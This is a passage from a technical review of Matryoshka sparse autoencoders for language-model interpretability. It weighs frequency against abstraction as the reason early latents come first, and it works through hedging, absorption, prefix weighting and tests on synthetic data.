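A larger magnitude can also move a general concept earlier in the order. In the same invented text, comma occurs 50 times and animal 30 times, so the animal feature would come first if it were more than 1.29 times as strong as the comma feature. If language models tend to represent abstract concepts with larger magnitudes, early latents would be more abstract than their frequencies predict. The latents would still be ordered by error saved, but a researcher who compared only frequencies could take the result as evidence for the abstraction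 explanation.

### Generality can act through frequency

The abstraction explanation is most plausible when many concepts share a direction. Suppose twenty kinds of animal each occur on 0.1% of tokens, and each kind's activation vector is the sum of a shared animal direction and its own direction, both with magnitude 1. The shared direction is present on 2% of tokens and contributes 0.02, twenty times as much as the direction of any single animal. It would be misleading to ask whether generality or frequency puts the animal latent first, since the concept is frequent because it covers twenty kinds.

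Breadth can increase magnitude too, if several children are present at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, model a family of concepts, such as fruit with its children apple, banana and pear. Each of $K$ children is independently active with probability $p$. If $S$ is the set of active children and $k$ is their number, the activation vector is

$$\mathbf{x} = k\,\mathbf{v} + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{r}_i$$

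where $\mathbf{v}$ is the parent direction, $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the direction specific to child $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the specific directions. The parent direction has magnitude $k$, so it is three times as strong when three fruits are present as when there is one. With eight children, $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, which are among the settings the authors simulate, the formula for the contribution gives 7.44 for the parent direction and 0.075 for each specific one. After the bias correction the values are 1.68 and 0.0525, a ratio of $K/\alpha^2 = 32$.

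Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found a similar effect in the order in which a network learns. They trained deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, to predict the properties of items such as canary, salmon, oak and rose. The networks learned to separate animals from plants before they separated birds from fish. The broader distinction explains more of the training data, so it has a larger singular value, which measures how strongly a set of items is associated with a set of properties. Learning time is roughly inversely proportional to this value. The result is about order during training rather than position in a dictionary, but in both cases a broad concept comes first because it accounts for more of the data.

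A prefix with a single latent does not necessarily learn the parent direction, but one of Zhang and colleagues' predictions depends on it doing so. They calculate how high the penalty on active latents must be before representing a whole family by its parent gives a lower loss than representing it by its children. For an ordinary SAE, the threshold is $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$ when $k$ children are active. For a Matryoshka SAE, it falls to $\alpha^2$, provided that the first latent already represents the parent. Adding a child's specific direction then requires one extra active latent and reduces the reconstruction error by $\alpha^2$.

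In their appendix, they show that the proviso does not follow from the loss. The average activation vector in their model is $Kp\,\mathbf{v} + \alpha p \sum_i \mathbf{r}_i$, which includes every child's direction as well as the parent's. They conclude that the first latent aligns with the parent only under an additional assumption about centering, symmetry or optimisation. Subtracting the mean alone isn't enough, because the direction of greatest variance is still the average of the child vectors. For the settings above, that average has a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the parent direction, so the first latent would be close to the parent direction but include a little of each child's.

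The model also has only one family, so it doesn't test whether a general concept would come before an unrelated narrow one. Suppose that deception and the name of one football club each occur on 0.1% of tokens, always with an activation vector of squared length 2. The club's vector is the same every time, so a single latent can reconstruct all of it and reduce the average squared error by 0.002. Each deception vector has a shared part and a part specific to the kind of deception, such as lies, bluffs or forged signatures, and each part has squared length 1. A latent for the shared part reduces the error by only 0.001, or slightly more if it mixes in some of the specific parts, so the football club comes first.

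The abstraction explanation predicts the opposite order for this pair. The two concepts tie only if the shared part of deception is as strong as the club's whole vector. An experimenter comparing concepts "of equal strength" therefore has to decide whether to equalise the whole activation vectors or only the directions that the latents are supposed to represent. Equalising the whole vectors makes the loss favour the narrow concept, because one latent can capture more of a vector that is always the same.

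### How training produces an order

When the prefixes are fixed, the training loss does not determine the order of latents within each group. Rippel and colleagues had made the same point about nested dropout, where the order of two neighbouring units no longer matters if a cut-off between them has zero probability. In the main Gemma-2-2B SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues, the last of the five groups contains 34,816 latents, more than half the dictionary.

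Wang and colleagues measured the lack of order within groups by training SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B from different random starting points. They matched the latents of each pair of SAEs by decoder direction and calculated the rank correlation between their positions. In SAEs with fixed prefixes, the correlation was close to zero over the first group of 128 latents and rose to around 0.5 when they included later groups. For their ordered SAE, it reached almost 0.8. Since the starting points differed, something about the data must determine much of a latent's position. The measurement does not show what that is, and both explanations predict such agreement.

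Random prefixes order latents more finely, but unevenly. Bussmann and colleagues draw the lengths from a truncated Pareto distribution with parameter 0.5, which produces many short prefixes and few long ones. In their experiments on artificial data, each batch had ten prefixes, one of which was always the full dictionary. If lengths can range from 1 to 65,536, at least one of the nine random prefixes ends between latents 100 and 200 in about 24% of batches, but between latents 10,000 and 20,000 in under 3%. The loss therefore orders latents much more strictly at the start of the dictionary than in the rest. Nabeshima pointed out that a prefix rarely ends between any given pair of adjacent latents, and suspected that this still allows absorption when the child occurs about as often as the parent occurs without the child.

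Gradient descent cannot swap two latents directly. If a strong feature has a latent only in group 4, the first three prefixes cannot reconstruct it, and their errors all push some earlier latent towards the feature. Once an earlier latent represents it, prefixes that include group 4 count the feature twice and reconstruct it too strongly, which pushes the group 4 latent towards something else. This process is not guaranteed to end in the best order.

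The order is also the same for every input, which is why frequency matters. If the order could change from token to token, a rare feature could come first whenever it was present. In an online discussion, someone suggested such a scheme, which would sum losses over a list of the latents active on each input. Bussmann doubted that it would prevent absorption. Once an "Elephant" latent has absorbed that word, the latent for words beginning with E is no longer active on it, so it would not be on the list.

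Nabeshima's first version re-sorted the latents after every batch instead of leaving their order to gradient descent. It ranked them by their squared activations, weighted by the size of their decoder directions, and put the largest first. This quantity estimates $p\,m^2$, so the order followed the reconstruction contribution by design. Nabeshima later rechecked the evidence and was no longer confident that sorting helped. Without sorting, reconstruction seemed slightly better for a given number of active latents, the latents looked reasonable at a quick glance, and the SAE solved the artificial test about as often.

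This does not show that the unsorted version learns the same order, and one simulation suggests that training can produce an order far from it. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 features in 80 dimensions, with frequency falling steeply from the first feature to the last. They compared each latent's position with the frequency rank of the feature it matched best. The average rank correlation was 0.73 for the ordered SAE, 0.12 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes, and 0.05 for those with random prefixes. Perfect sorting into five equal groups would give 0.96, even with a random order inside each group.

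However, the Matryoshka SAEs had also failed to learn many of the features, and a latent's position means little if the latent does not represent its matched feature. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its matched feature was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for the ordered SAE. The ordered SAE was also trained with a schedule that freezes latents one at a time from the front, which Wang and colleagues found to improve the order in this test.

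### What changes to the loss do to the order

Nabeshima asked whether the prefix losses should have different weights. In the simplified model, any positive weights lead to the same best order. A feature in an earlier group reduces the error in every prefix that includes the later group, and in at least one more, so the features with the largest contributions should still come first. The weights only change how much the loss falls when a feature moves to an earlier group.

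The table shows the total weight on a feature's contribution in each group, as a percentage of the first group's weight, for three weighting schemes. The second scheme weights each prefix in proportion to the number of latents it adds, a rule that Bussmann and colleagues tested. The third follows *Feature Hedging* and gives each prefix a fixed multiple of the next longer prefix's weight.

| Weighting | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
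|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Proportional to group size | 100 | 97 | 91 | 78 | 53 |
| Multiplier of 0.75 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 57 | 33 |

With weights proportional to group size, a feature loses only 3% of its weight by moving from the first group to the second, so the loss does little to keep those two groups in order. Bussmann and colleagues found that this weighting raised the language model's performance on reconstructed activations to that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE but made absorption worse, and they kept equal weights. *Feature Hedging* found that a compromise, with a multiplier of about 0.75, did better than either equal weights or an ordinary SAE on three of its measures, including how well a single latent can identify a concept.

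In another experiment, Bussmann and colleagues stopped the error of a longer prefix from adjusting the latents in earlier groups. Normally these adjustments make an early latent adapt to the later ones as well as to its own prefix. Without them, the first group trains only on its own reconstruction error, the next group learns to correct what is left, and so on. Early latents are therefore rewarded only for the error they reduce by themselves. This variant reduced absorption when few latents were active, but it worsened reconstruction and made single latents less able to identify concepts.

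These experiments measured the quality of the whole dictionary, and none recorded which concepts moved between groups. Any conclusions they support about order therefore come from the loss formula, not from observed positions.

The number of groups affects which positions count as early. Bussmann and colleagues compared their usual five groups with three and ten, in dictionaries of 65,536 latents. The first group had 8,192 latents with three groups, 2,048 with five and 384 with ten. If each SAE sorted its features perfectly by contribution, the feature ranked 5,000th would be in the first of three groups, the second of five or the fifth of ten. Compared with five groups, three improved reconstruction but increased absorption, and ten had roughly the opposite effect.

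## Does an early latent hold the parent concept or a mixture weighted by frequency?

In theory, an early latent holds a mixture of the parent's direction and part of each child's direction, with a larger part for more frequent children. David Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso named this failure "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*.

Hedging occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features and some features are correlated. A latent for one feature can then lower the squared error by including part of another feature that has no latent of its own. The short prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so hedging should affect the early latents most. In the comma example, the first prefix has a latent for $\mathbf{p}$, the direction common to all punctuation, but none for $\mathbf{c}$, the direction specific to commas. If the punctuation latent includes a little of $\mathbf{c}$,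 the prefix reconstructs commas better and other marks slightly worse.

### How hedging differs from absorption

Absorption uses one fewer active latent for the same reconstruction, while hedging reduces the reconstruction error without using fewer active latents. Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure to use few active latents | squared error |
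| Features with their own latent | both | only one |
| Gets worse when the SAE is | wider | narrower |
| Parent latent's encoder | subtracts the child's direction | adds part of the child's direction |
| Parent latent's decoder | stays correct | adds part of the child's direction |
| Required relation | parent and child | any correlation |

A high cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions does not rule out hedging, because hedging changes both directions in the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between the two directions, and they concluded from a median similarity of 0.94 that it did not explain their results.

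### The one-latent case

The size of the mixture is easy to calculate for an SAE with a single latent. Suppose the encoder and decoder share one unit direction $\mathbf{l}$ (tied weights) and there are no biases. The latent's value is $\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, the reconstruction is $(\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{l}$, and the squared error is

$$\|\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{l}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{x}\|^2 - (\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$$

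Only the last term depends on the latent, so the best direction maximizes the average of $(\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$. That direction is the top eigenvector of the second-moment matrix $\mathbf{M} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top]$.

In the main example in *Feature Hedging*, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. Both have magnitude 1 and their directions are orthogonal. The parent is therefore present alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. With the parent's direction as the first coordinate and the child's as the second,

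$$\mathbf{M} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top eigenvector is proportional to $(1,\ 0.236)$, so the child's weight is 0.236 times the parent's. The researchers trained a one-latent SAE on such data and measured a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder. Their SAE also had biases, and including the best decoder bias in the calculation raises the ratio to 0.25.

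The mixture has a lower average error because the errors are squared. A latent for the parent alone has no error when the parent is alone and an error of 1 when the child is present, which averages 0.05 over all inputs. The mixed latent has errors of 0.053 and 0.553 in these cases, which average 0.038. Mixing adds a small error in the common case but reduces the large error in the rarer one. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often.

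The researchers also plotted the loss for two cases in which the parent is present on 40% of inputs. In one, the parent is usually alone, and in the other, the child usually accompanies it. In both plots, the best latent lies between the parent's direction and the sum of the parent's and child's directions, and the eigenvector gives its exact position.

| Parent alone | Parent with child | Child's share of the parent's occurrences | Child's weight relative to the parent's |
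|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 30% | 75% | 0.85 |

The parent is equally frequent in the last two rows, and its direction is the same, but the latents differ considerably. With a weight of 0.85, the "general" latent is close to a latent for the parent and child together. If $q$ is the child's share of the parent's occurrences, the ratio is

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{(1-q)^2 + 4q^2} - (1-q)}{2q}$$

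The parent's frequency cancels out of the ratio. The ratio is roughly $q$ for a rare child and reaches 1 only if the parent always occurs with the child.

The same calculation works for several mutually exclusive children. In the invented text, 50 of the 120 punctuation marks are commas and 45 are periods. If the other 25 are split about equally among six other kinds and every direction has magnitude 1, the best single latent gives the comma direction 0.45 times the weight it gives $\mathbf{p}$, the period direction 0.39 times, and each of the others about 0.03 times. This latent's value is about 40% higher on a comma than on one of the rare marks, whereas a latent for $\mathbf{p}$ alone would have the same value on all of them. An activation threshold would therefore zero the mixed latent on the rare marks first, and a researcher looking at its strongest examples would see mostly commas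 and periods.

Hedging can also occur between correlated features that have no hierarchical relationship. In another experiment, a second feature was present on 20% of the inputs that had the first feature and 10% of those that didn't. The SAE's single latent included part of the second feature when the sparsity penalty was low, but not when it was high. With the two percentages reversed, the latent included a negative part of the second feature, and raising the penalty did not remove it. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly in each case. An early latent could therefore contain negative parts of concepts that tend to be absent when its own concept is present, even if no taxonomy connects them.

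Too few active latents can cause similar mixing even when the dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of only 5, the trained SAE mixed correlated features and had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the true features with the same L0. The latents for frequent features were affected most. This is a concern for early Matryoshka latents, which tend to be frequent. When the SAE was too narrow, with 25 latents for the 50 features, some mixing remained even at the best L0.

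### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot directly measure how much of a child feature's direction a latent contains. *Feature Hedging* instead measures how existing latents change when the SAE gets new ones. If an old latent includes part of a feature that had no latent of its own, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature.

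The researchers trained an SAE with $L$ latents on 250 million tokens and made two copies. They added 64 latents to one copy and trained both on another 250 million tokens. For each original latent $i$, let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ be the difference between its decoder directions in the two copies. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \|\text{Proj}(\boldsymbol{\delta}_i, \mathbf{W}_{\text{new}})\| - \|\text{Proj}(\boldsymbol{\delta}_i, \mathbf{W}_{\text{rand}})\| \Big)$$

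The first term is the part of the change that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions. The second is the same quantity for 64 random directions, which corrects for overlap that would occur by chance. The measure uses decoders because absorption by a new child latent changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

Among SAEs tested on Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree fell as width increased but did not reach zero in any SAE. It was much higher at 4,096 latents and below. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on the total size of the latent values. L0 and the choice of layer affected hedging much less than width did.

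Part of the fall in $h$ with width may come from how it is measured. Adding 64 latents increases a dictionary of 128 by half but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. If each new latent changes a few old ones, the average change over all old latents will be smaller in a wide dictionary, even if the affected latents hedge just as much. $h$ also rose with the number of latents added, up to about 250. The result is therefore better evidence that hedging occurs at every tested width than of how much it decreases with width.

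These measurements were made on ordinary SAEs, not on prefixes of Matryoshka SAEs. The usual first prefix has 2,048 latents, which is within the range where hedging was strongest. But its latents also train on the errors of the longer prefixes, which have latents for many of the features the first prefix lacks. The measurements therefore make hedging in early latents likely, but they don't show how large it is.

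One case study suggests what the mixture looks like. Researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it learned to fire on references to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The original latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets but also other files. This is consistent with a parent latent that had included part of a common child. This is only one example, and the researchers found it by looking for the largest change.

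### Reweighting the prefixes

Hedging adds part of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts it. The same researchers propose a balanced Matryoshka SAE, designed to make the two effects cancel. It multiplies the error of each prefix by a weight $\beta$. A high weight on a short prefix causes more hedging, and a low weight allows more absorption.

They tested this on a parent present on 25% of inputs, with three children each present on 15% of those inputs. The only short prefix contained one latent. Training started from the correct solution, so any departure would be due to the loss. When the first latent trained only on its own prefix's error, it included part of every child. With no weight on the short prefix, as in an ordinary SAE, the first latent's encoder subtracted every child. At $\beta = 0.25$, the two effects nearly cancelled.

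This worked because the children were equally frequent. When the children instead appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight suited all three. At the best compromise, $\beta = 0.17$, the parent latent still included some of the most frequent child and absorbed some of the rarest. A child's frequency thus affects both how much of it ends up in the parent latent and whether the SAE adds or subtracts it.

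The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, using ten random seeds for each weighting. The multiplier of about 0.75 did best on single-latent probing, feature splitting, and targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. Absorption remained low. Higher multipliers did better on a fourth measure, spurious correlation removal. The researchers could not explain why its results differed from those of targeted probe perturbation, which should measure the same thing.

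A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), weakens this evidence. It found that scores on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal could fall as an SAE trained for longer, and it recommends using neither measure. Single-latent probing was also noisy, with each of three training seeds producing a different winner among four similar Matryoshka designs. Using ten seeds per weighting helps reduce the noise, but without the two unreliable measures, only probing and feature splitting support 0.75, and the audit did not cover feature splitting. None of the measures directly tests whether an early latent contains only its parent concept.

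The remaining error may also differ in direction between models. Hedging alone would make a parent latent's value rise with the child's. Grandien and colleagues instead found soft absorption, in which the parent's value falls as the child's rises, even in Matryoshka SAEs for image models. Absorption therefore seems to have been the stronger effect for the pairs they studied, unless the image model itself represents the parent more weakly when the child is strong.

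Nesting has benefits despite hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *SynthSAEBench* that Matryoshka latents matched the true features of synthetic data better overall than the latents of four other designs.

### Is the mixture a mistake?

Chanin first described the problem in the online discussion of Nabeshima's original version. He trained a small Matryoshka SAE, with one latent in its short prefix, on a parent with two children. That latent included part of both children, and so did the only latent of an ordinary one-latent SAE. Nabeshima found that the mixing persisted even when every batch included every possible prefix. He suggested that this happens because some prefixes always contain the parent's latent without the child's, and their errors push the parent's latent towards the child.

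Later latents have to correct the mixture. In the punctuation example, the early latent supplies 0.45 of the comma direction and 0.39 of the period direction. To reconstruct a comma exactly, the comma latent must add the missing 0.55 of the comma direction and subtract 0.39 of the period direction. Nabeshima and Chanin both saw these negative components in their toy models, so hedging in an early latent also changes what later latents represent.

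Nabeshima questioned whether the mixture was wrong. Suppose two children each appear in 40% of the parent's occurrences, never together, and the parent is alone in the other 20%. The activation vectors form three clusters that point in fairly similar directions. A reasonable SAE could have one latent meaning "one of these clusters is present" and one for each cluster. The first latent's decoder direction would naturally include a little of both children. Nabeshima called this argument sketchy and said there was no good answer to how SAEs should behave in such cases. Chanin replied that an SAE should at least recover the true features in toy data, where the experimenter knows them, since otherwise there is little reason to trust it on a language model.

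Chanin's standard is clear when the parent sometimes occurs alone, because those inputs show its direction. But every real punctuation mark is a particular mark, so the parent direction $\mathbf{p}$ never occurs alone. One can describe a comma as $\mathbf{p}$ plus $\mathbf{c}$, or as the mixed direction plus a correction. Both descriptions are exact and use two active latents, so one cannot tell from the activation vectors alone which is right. The Matryoshka loss is lower for the mixture because it reconstructs more when used alone.

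In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that calling a merged latent an error requires saying what the SAE was supposed to recover. The model may itself merge correlated features, in which case a merged latent would describe it correctly. They also point out that Matryoshka training imposes a hierarchy in advance, so the hierarchy is not evidence that the model uses one. Resolving the dispute for a real parent concept would require evidence about how later layers use the early latent's direction. For example, one could test whether adding that direction to an activation vector makes the model behave as if the input contained a comma or just some punctuation mark.

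### What the mixture means for the two explanations

The frequency explanation predicts a mixture weighted by frequency. If the loss favors whatever reduces squared error the most, a common child should contribute more to the early latent than a rare one. Training the autoencoder on text with more question marks would also change the latent, even if the language model and its punctuation direction stayed the same.

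The abstraction explanation can treat the children's parts as contamination of a latent that mainly represents the parent. The one-latent case is compatible with this, since the parent's direction has at least as much weight as any child's if all directions are equally strong. But abstraction doesn't explain why the contamination would follow frequency. If the number of kinds a latent covers were what mattered, a question mark should have as much weight as a comma. Nabeshima reads the latent as meaning "one of these clusters is present", which makes it general by definition, but the average of the clusters still weights each one by its share of the occurrences.

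Mixing also slightly changes the previous section's comparison of deception with the name of a football club, in which the club came first. Suppose that a concept has $K$ equally frequent kinds, never two at once, and that the shared direction and each kind's own direction all have magnitude 1. A latent for the shared direction alone saves an error of 1 per occurrence. By the same eigenvector calculation, the best mixed latent saves

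$$1 + \frac{1}{K}$$

That is 2 for the club, which has only one kind, 1.5 for a concept with two kinds, and 1.05 for one with twenty. Mixing therefore reduces the narrow concept's lead without removing it. Once a concept has several kinds, their number matters little. Going from five to twenty reduces the saving by only about 12%, which a modest difference in frequency or magnitude could easily outweigh.

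## What do tests on synthetic data with known concepts show?

Tests on synthetic data show that Matryoshka SAEs often recover parent features that ordinary SAEs lose. They do not show whether generality or frequency puts those features first, because the parents in these tests were also more frequent than their children.

Synthetic data could in principle separate frequency from abstraction. The experimenter chooses each feature's direction, frequency, magnitude and place in the hierarchy, and can compare the trained latents with the true features.

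### A tree of twenty features

In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Nabeshima (2024) tested the method on a small tree of features, and Bussmann and colleagues used a similar tree in the joint paper. A program generates each input by working down the tree from a root that is always present and does not count as a feature. A child can appear only if its parent is present, and then does so with a set probability. The input is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. The joint paper's tree has 20 features in 20 dimensions, all with magnitude 1, and inputs contain 1.23 features on average. In Nabeshima's version, the magnitudes vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

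The ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs each had one latent per feature. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, but in the Matryoshka SAE the parent latents kept firing. Each of its decoder directions closely matched one true feature, with small traces of others.

Nabeshima reported that the Matryoshka SAE learned the true features on most runs, but that in the others a few latents, usually just one, got stuck. One of two runs that included every possible prefix in each batch still missed a feature. The joint paper gives no success rate.

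Even a perfect success rate would not explain the order. A feature's frequency in such a tree is the product of the probabilities on its path from the root:

$$p = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_d$$

Here $d$ is the feature's depth, and $q_i$ is the probability of including the feature at step $i$, given that its parent is present. Every $q_i$ is below 1, so a child is always rarer than its parent. With equal magnitudes, the child also contributes less to reconstruction, by the same factor. The parent would therefore come first whether the loss sorted features by frequency, contribution or generality.

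The joint paper also doesn't report where the parents' latents ended up. To compare activations, Bussmann and colleagues matched each true feature to its closest latent, regardless of that latent's position in the dictionary. Nabeshima's first version re-sorted the latents by contribution after every batch, so an early position for the parents would have resulted from the sorting. The experiments in *Feature Hedging* don't show where training would place the parent either, because the experimenters assigned it to the short prefix.

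### Recovering a tree without ordering it

*From Flat to Hierarchical* uses a version of the same tree and gives all its frequencies. The tree has eleven top-level features, three of which have three children each. Every input contains one top-level feature and at most one child. All magnitudes come from the same distribution, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.25. The last column below follows from these figures.

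| Type of feature | Number | Depth | Children | Frequency | Reconstruction contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level, with children | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20% | 0.46 |
| Top-level, without children | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.12 |
| Child | 9 | 2 | 0 | 4% | 0.09 |

The first two rows do not separate generality from frequency, because the parent features in the first row cover several kinds and are also four times as frequent as the childless features in the second. The two sets are on different branches, so the parents could have been made rarer than the childless features. If the parents had occurred on 3% of inputs instead of 20%, ordering by frequency would have put the childless features first, while ordering by generality would have put the parents first.

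The experimenters instead varied how similar siblings' directions were, while keeping the two levels orthogonal. They trained ordinary, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and their own MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit. Its encoder selects the latent whose decoder direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder.

The ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE failed on two of the four runs shown for orthogonal siblings. On the other two it avoided absorption, but its sibling latents pointed slightly away from each other, as one would expect if they were correcting a parent latent that contained parts of every child. When the true siblings had similar directions, the Matryoshka SAE's latents did not preserve that similarity. MP-SAE recovered the tree exactly at sibling similarities of 0 and 0.3, and partly at 0.6.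 At 0.9, it kept the levels separate but no longer reproduced the similarity between siblings.

The comparison was slightly uneven. The other SAEs trained towards the true average of 1.36 active latents, whereas MP-SAE could keep selecting latents until little of the input was left to reconstruct. MP-SAE was also designed for this kind of hierarchy.

MP-SAE orders its latents separately for each input, based on how strongly each feature is present. Parent and child magnitudes come from the same distribution in this data, so an MP-SAE that has learned the correct directions should select the child before the parent about half the time. An SAE can therefore recover parent features without putting them first, so successful recovery is not evidence that latents are ordered from general to specific.

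### A larger benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to test SAEs at a more realistic scale. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. The cosine similarity between a feature and its most similar neighbour is about 0.15 on average.

For each input, the program first draws a set of weakly correlated features. Their frequencies range from 40% to 0.05% and follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few features are very common and most are rare. The program then removes every feature whose parent is absent and, if several siblings remain, keeps one at random. It raises the sampling probabilities in advance to compensate for these removals. The mean magnitude falls from 5 for the first feature to 4 for the last, and a child is stronger on inputs where its parent is stronger.

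The hierarchy contains 10,880 features in 128 trees, each with four children per node and three levels below the root. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. The program fills the trees breadth-first in order of decreasing frequency, so no child is more frequent than its parent. Because siblings exclude each other, an average child is at most a quarter as frequent as its parent and would need twice the magnitude to contribute as much, but in the benchmark its mean magnitude is slightly lower than the parent's.

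Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five seeds per setting. The Matryoshka SAEs had prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. They paired each latent with a different true feature and measured how closely the decoder directions matched those features. They also used an F1 score to measure how accurately each latent's firing indicated the presence of its best-matching feature.

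Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures, despite poor reconstruction. Their highest F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on the correct answers. They did worse at the lowest L0 values, where many of their latents almost never fired.

MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly, although it had succeeded on the small tree. When the experimenters reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its match to the true features got worse. They conclude that it uses the overlap to reduce error without learning the features. The small tree had 20 features in 20 dimensions and no overlap between levels, which probably made it unusually easy for matching pursuit.

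Three variations of the benchmark changed frequency, magnitude and depth, but none set one against another:

- **Frequency.** Multiplying all the firing probabilities by a common factor made features rarer without deliberately changing which were more frequent. Matryoshka SAEs still had the best scores.
- **Magnitude.** The standard deviation of the magnitudes, the same for every feature, ranged from 0.5 to 10. A larger spread improved the match to the true directions but lowered the F1 score for every design. At the highest values, ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best match.
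- **Depth.** A deeper hierarchy had 128 roots, two children per node and six levels below the root. The ranking of the designs stayed much the same.

The magnitude test comes closest to making children contribute more than their parents. A child's magnitude is multiplied by its parent's relative strength, so a wide spread increases the child's mean squared magnitude. At a standard deviation of 10, the increase is roughly a factor of 1.5 per level. This isn't enough to offset the difference in frequency, because the average child occurs at most a quarter as often as its parent.

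The paper does not report where the parents' latents fall in the order. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the Matryoshka loss encourages "more common, general concepts" to take the early positions, which combines the frequency and abstraction explanations. Their scores compare latents with features regardless of position, so the scores cannot be used to test this claim.

The order would be fairly easy to check, since the first prefix has 128 latents and there are 128 root features. How informative the result would be depends on how the program fills the trees, and the paper's description fits either of two procedures. If the program fills the first level of all the trees before starting the second, the roots are also the most frequent features, so they should come first under either explanation. If it completes one tree before starting the next, a root in a late tree can be rarer than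 a leaf in an early one, and comparing the positions of such pairs would help separate depth from frequency.

### An order without any hierarchy

Wang and colleagues measured the position of latents on synthetic data with no parent or child features, so no feature was more general than another. Their ordered SAE still arranged its latents roughly by frequency, so differences in frequency are enough to produce an order when training is strict. Generality might also have an effect in hierarchical data.

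The result for ordinary Matryoshka training is much less clear. With fixed prefixes, the correlation averaged 0.12 over ten seeds, but its reported standard deviation was 0.67, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for the other designs. The 0.67 may be a misprint for 0.067, in which case the order was consistently weak. If it is correct, some runs must have sorted the features fairly well and others must have nearly reversed them, and ten runs are too few to tell whether the true average is above zero.

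Poor recovery of the features could explain the weak order in that test, but probably doesn't explain it in a second test with 32 features in 16 dimensions. When the features were almost equally frequent, the Matryoshka SAEs matched them with an average similarity of about 0.9. The ordered SAE did about as well, and its latent order had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true frequency order, higher than the Matryoshka SAEs' correlation. But when frequencies are nearly equal, the loss depends little on the order of the latents, so this is a weak test of whether Matryoshka training sorts by frequency.

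### Combinations that remain untested

The parent's frequency advantage is even larger in the synthetic families of Zhang and colleagues. With eight children, each present on 30% of inputs, the parent is present on 94%. Their formula for when the parent alone is the more efficient representation agreed with an exact calculation to within about 5% in all 30 settings. SAEs trained on such data switched representations at roughly the predicted point in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, all with 16 children, the SAE kept a parent latent alongside the child latents. These experiments did not test where latents fall in the Matryoshka ordering.

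| Test | Frequency and depth | Magnitude | Position of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabeshima | parents more frequent than children | nearly equal | sorted by contribution during training |
| Bussmann and colleagues | parents more frequent than children | equal | not reported |
| *From Flat to Hierarchical* | parents more frequent than all other features | same distribution | not reported |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | parents at least as frequent as children | slightly lower for rarer features | not reported |
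| Zhang and colleagues | parent more frequent than children | parent stronger when more children are present | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | no hierarchy | same distribution | compared with frequency |

None of these tests compares a rare parent with a more frequent childless feature on another branch, or compares two equally frequent and equally strong features when only one has children.

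The tests also lack features that are both strong and rare. Making the rarest features the strongest in data without a hierarchy would show whether latents are ordered by frequency or by contribution to reconstruction. In data with a tree of features, making a child much stronger than its parent would test Chanin's prediction that the child takes the earlier position and absorbs the parent.

The SynthSAEBench software already lets users choose the frequencies, magnitudes and hierarchy. Training one SAE on the standard benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 data-centre graphics processor, so the computing time needed is unlikely to have prevented these tests.

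## How frequent and how general are the early latents in language models?

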